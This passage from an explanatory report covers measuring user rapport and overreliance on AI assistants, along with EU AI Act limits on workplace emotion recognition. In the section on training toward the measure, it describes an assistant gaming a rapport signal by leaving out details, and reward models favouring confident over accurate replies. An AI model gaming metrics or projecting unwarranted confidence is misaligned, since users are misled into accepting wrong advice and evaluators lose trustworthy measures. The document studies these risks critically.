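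Testing a rapport measure over repeated sessions matters because rapport develops. If friendliness is most important in the first hours and smooth coordination later, as the 1990 account suggests for people, a signal of friendliness may stop being informative after a few weeks. A researcher could run five weekly sessions and use the signal from each to predict how people handle wrong advice in the next. This would also show whether the signal ranks people similarly from week to week.

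People who dislike the assistant will be more likely to drop out of the study, which would raise average rapport even if nobody had come to like the assistant more. The researcher therefore has to follow the same people over time and report how those who left had scored.

### If developers train toward the measure

A signal that passes all these tests can stop working once a developer uses it as a target. Suppose signal B is that the user asks many questions, and half of users do. With the better AI, they get an average of 67% of the disagreements right. The developer then rewards the assistant when users ask many questions, until 90% of users do.

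If the additional users had become better at judging advice, average accuracy would rise to about 73%. But the assistant could also prompt more questions by leaving out details or ending each reply with an invitation to ask more. Those users would then judge advice no better than before, and accuracy would stay at 67% even though the signal indicated a large improvement. Refitting the model would reveal the problem, because b3 would fall from 1.13 to about 0.60.

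Training toward signal A would be worse, even if it worked as intended. Users who moved from low to high on signal A would accept 55% of wrong advice instead of 40%. With an accurate AI, their overall accuracy would still rise, so the developer might see no reason to stop.

Ordinary training may already encourage AI models to sound more confident than they should. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites evidence that reward models tend to favour certainty over accuracy, and that raters often prefer confident-sounding replies whether or not they are correct. If confident replies also put users at ease, rewarding signs of ease would strengthen this tendency.

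A company can cause this problem even without training on the signal. If it builds 20 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the highest score, it selects for whatever raises the score. The safest course is to use the signal only for monitoring, and to choose between versions by how people respond to correct advice and planted errors. Evaluators should refit the model with new people after each major update.

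### What the law allows at work

Some of these measures may be illegal in EU workplaces, even if they work well. The AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's online overview of the law.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, but they count typing patterns, eye movements, heartbeats and EEG as biometric. They also list satisfaction as an emotion and warn against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. A system that used employees' heart rates to estimate how much they liked an assistant would therefore probably break the law.

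| Measure used on employees | Likely position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Alignment calculated from written chat | Outside the ban |
| Record of which sources someone opened | Probably outside the ban |
| Gaze, used only to see whether someone looked at the source | Probably outside the ban |
| Gaze, heart rate, EEG or typing patterns, used to infer liking or comfort | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
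| Signs of fatigue in a pilot or driver | Outside the ban, because fatigue is not an emotion |

The guidelines allow software that tracks where students look during an online exam, but they ban emotion recognition systems that infer students' interest and attention. They could be read as either allowing or banning a program that uses gaze to estimate how vigilant someone is.

It is also unclear whether an employer could use biometric data to predict that someone is about to accept an answer, since that is arguably an intention and not an emotion. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the EU AI Act's ban covers intentions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban itself mentions only emotions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, as the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited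 artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains.

The exceptions are narrow. "Safety" means protecting life and health, which excludes fraud prevention and general stress monitoring. An employer may measure anxiety in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but may not use the results to judge that person's performance. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't reach human resources or affect the person's job. An organisation might use such training to show employees when they tend to stop checking an AI's work.

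The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university could therefore run a validation study that an employer could not later turn into routine monitoring. Outside work and education, emotion recognition from biometric data is generally legal but counts as high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such systems until 2 December 2027.

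### Consent and cultural bias

An employee's consent does not lift the ban. Where an exception applies, employers should still consult workers and obtain consent under data protection law, according to the guidelines. Such consent offers little protection if an employee fears the consequences of refusing. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position.

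Validation studies raise another consent problem because researchers deliberately give participants wrong advice. Researchers can warn participants that some answers will be wrong without saying which, though this may make participants more careful than usual. Afterwards, researchers should correct every planted error and let participants withdraw their data. They should also avoid questions whose answers a participant might act on before the correction, such as when the participant's own lease ends.

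The AI Act's preamble gives one reason for doubting emotion recognition: people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Text-based signals have the same weakness. In some languages or workplaces, contradicting an adviser is rude, so a careful person might check the lease without challenging the assistant. A score based on challenges would rate that person as uncritical.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time on average, and compared reliance in English with that in other languages. Researchers should therefore estimate b2 and b3 for each language group before using a common cut-off. Even if a signal has the same b3 in every group, typical scores may differ, and a single cut-off would then flag too many people in one group and too few in another.

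### Proposals for testing before release

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* also proposes a measure called overreliance risk, which multiplies how often a model is overconfident by how often people rely on confident wording. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are old, but a developer could apply the same calculation to new models without running a full user study for every version. Because the measure multiplies two averages, it would overstate the true risk if people relied less on confident answers that were wrong than on confident answers that were right.

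*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* proposes, among other things, planting errors in controlled studies and comparing how often people rely on an answer with how often such answers are correct, while recording whether people check them. If people accept 80% of answers both on topics where the AI is right 90% of the time and on topics where it is right 50% of the time, their reliance doesn't track the AI's accuracy. This proposal is close to the design described above but doesn't include a test of rapport.

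The same paper suggests tracking how much of the AI's output people adopt over a session, and following up days or weeks later to see whether they achieved their goal. For open-ended tasks, it would define overreliance as relying on the AI and not getting the desired outcome. This is practical where there is no correct answer to check against, but it mixes judgement with luck, because someone can follow sound career advice and still not get the job.

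OpenAI already tests for something that sounds similar. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company would add "emotional reliance" to its standard safety testing for new models. In the tests described in *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, language models grade whether replies violate OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance in safety tests for users under 18.

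These tests grade the model's replies, not users' decisions. An assistant could pass by never encouraging attachment, yet give the tenant a wrong notice period in a tone that makes her less likely to check it. OpenAI could test for this by adding a user study with planted errors to its release process.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* has co-authors at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, so people at a major developer and a government evaluator know of the proposals, but this isn't evidence that either organisation uses them. Other developers and evaluators may run such studies without publishing them, so it is unclear whether anyone routinely measures how users handle right and wrong advice before releasing a model.
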